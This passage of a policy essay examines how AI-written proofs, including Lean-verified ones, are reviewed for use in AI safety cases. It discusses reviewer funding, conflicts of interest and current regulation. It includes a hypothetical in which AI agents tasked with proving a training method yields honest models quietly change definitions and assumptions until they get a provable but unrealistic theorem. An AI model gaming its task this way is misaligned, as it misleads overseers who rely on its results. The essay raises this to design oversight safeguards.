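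AI now writes a very large volume of mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then wrote the Lean version in 17 hours. The paper is 166 pages long. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One said it was "not written for humans".

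AI-written mathematics can hold up well under enough scrutiny. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. It finds no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result, though one reviewer wanted major revisions to a chapter. The audit did not recheck all the proofs. These were also famous results that many people wanted to examine, and an alignment lemma in the appendix to a safety case would attract far fewer readers.

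### Are proofs the easiest AI output to check?

A defender of AI-written theory could answer that most of these problems disappear if developers accept only machine-checked proofs. Lean checks a long proof as reliably as a short one, and an AI system's persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. Bowkis and colleagues themselves classify proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning one where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. On this view, theorems should be the most trustworthy part of an AI-written safety case.

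The reply is right about proofs. If agents write 1,000 proofs in Lean, people don't have to read them. But people still have to judge whether the statements mean what the developer says and whether the assumptions hold, and neither is a crisp task.

Machine checking can even make these other jobs harder. Suppose a company asks 1,000 agents to prove that its training method produces honest models. The agents can alter the definition of honesty, the mathematical model of training or the list of assumptions until they find something they can prove. Lean checks only whether the proof follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given, not whether they are realistic. The company may therefore receive a correctly proved theorem whose assumptions are the least like the real system, because that theorem was the easiest to prove.

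The company can limit this by settling the definitions and assumptions before the agents start. Reviewers would approve the exact Lean statement, and any agent that needed another assumption would have to ask for it. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule in their experiment, where each agent had to describe its method before training, and nobody could change the description after seeing the result. A person should also explain in ordinary language what the theorem means, as *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* recommends for all AI-produced mathematics. Under these rules, people have to judge only the statements the company wants to cite, rather than every statement its agents can prove.

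### Who pays, and who is qualified?

A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. First Proof reduced this problem while accepting money from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations. Abouzaid and colleagues used such donations to give each referee modest research funding, but not to pay the editors or directors. The people who contributed problems promised not to do paid work for AI companies for about six months. First Proof published the referees' reports along with the solutions.

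A regulator could run reviews of safety cases in the same way, with developers paying into a fund and the regulator choosing the reviewers. One difference is that reviewers would know whose model they were judging. The fund would still depend on the companies for money, so the law would have to make payment compulsory.

Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. UK AISI, a public body that employs specialists, would be a natural choice to review a safety case based on debate. But some of those specialists developed the theorem, so they would be reviewing their own work. Competing interests are common in such a small field. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that describes the First Proof results, discloses that nine of its authors had developed or led one of the systems tested. Developers could widen the pool by publishing their theorems and paying strangers for the errors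 they find. A reader's question online exposed the debate paper's unstated assumption about the two debaters' abilities.

Besides the published paper, the people who check assumptions need the model, the training records and permission to run their own tests. Only the developer can provide these.

Existing rules for outside review mostly cover risks and behaviour. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an independent audit. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for independent evaluations of the most capable models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's outside assessors and METR's review of Anthropic deal with empirical claims. None of these arrangements is known to require anyone to check a theorem. An assessor reviewing a whole safety case could ask about a theorem in it, but might not be able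 to follow the proof.

The closest thing to an outside body for reviewing theoretical claims is the independent mathematics advisory group that OpenAI announced in September. NPR reports that the group will help review and publish new results but will not advise on how fast the company pursues them. It covers mathematics in general, and its announced role does not include checking whether a model in training meets a theorem's assumptions.

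A regulator could require developers to name the people who checked the proof, the statement and the assumptions of every theorem in a safety case. Developers would also have to say who paid those people and what they had access to. If nobody outside the company had checked the assumptions, the developer would have to say so in the same sentence as the theorem.
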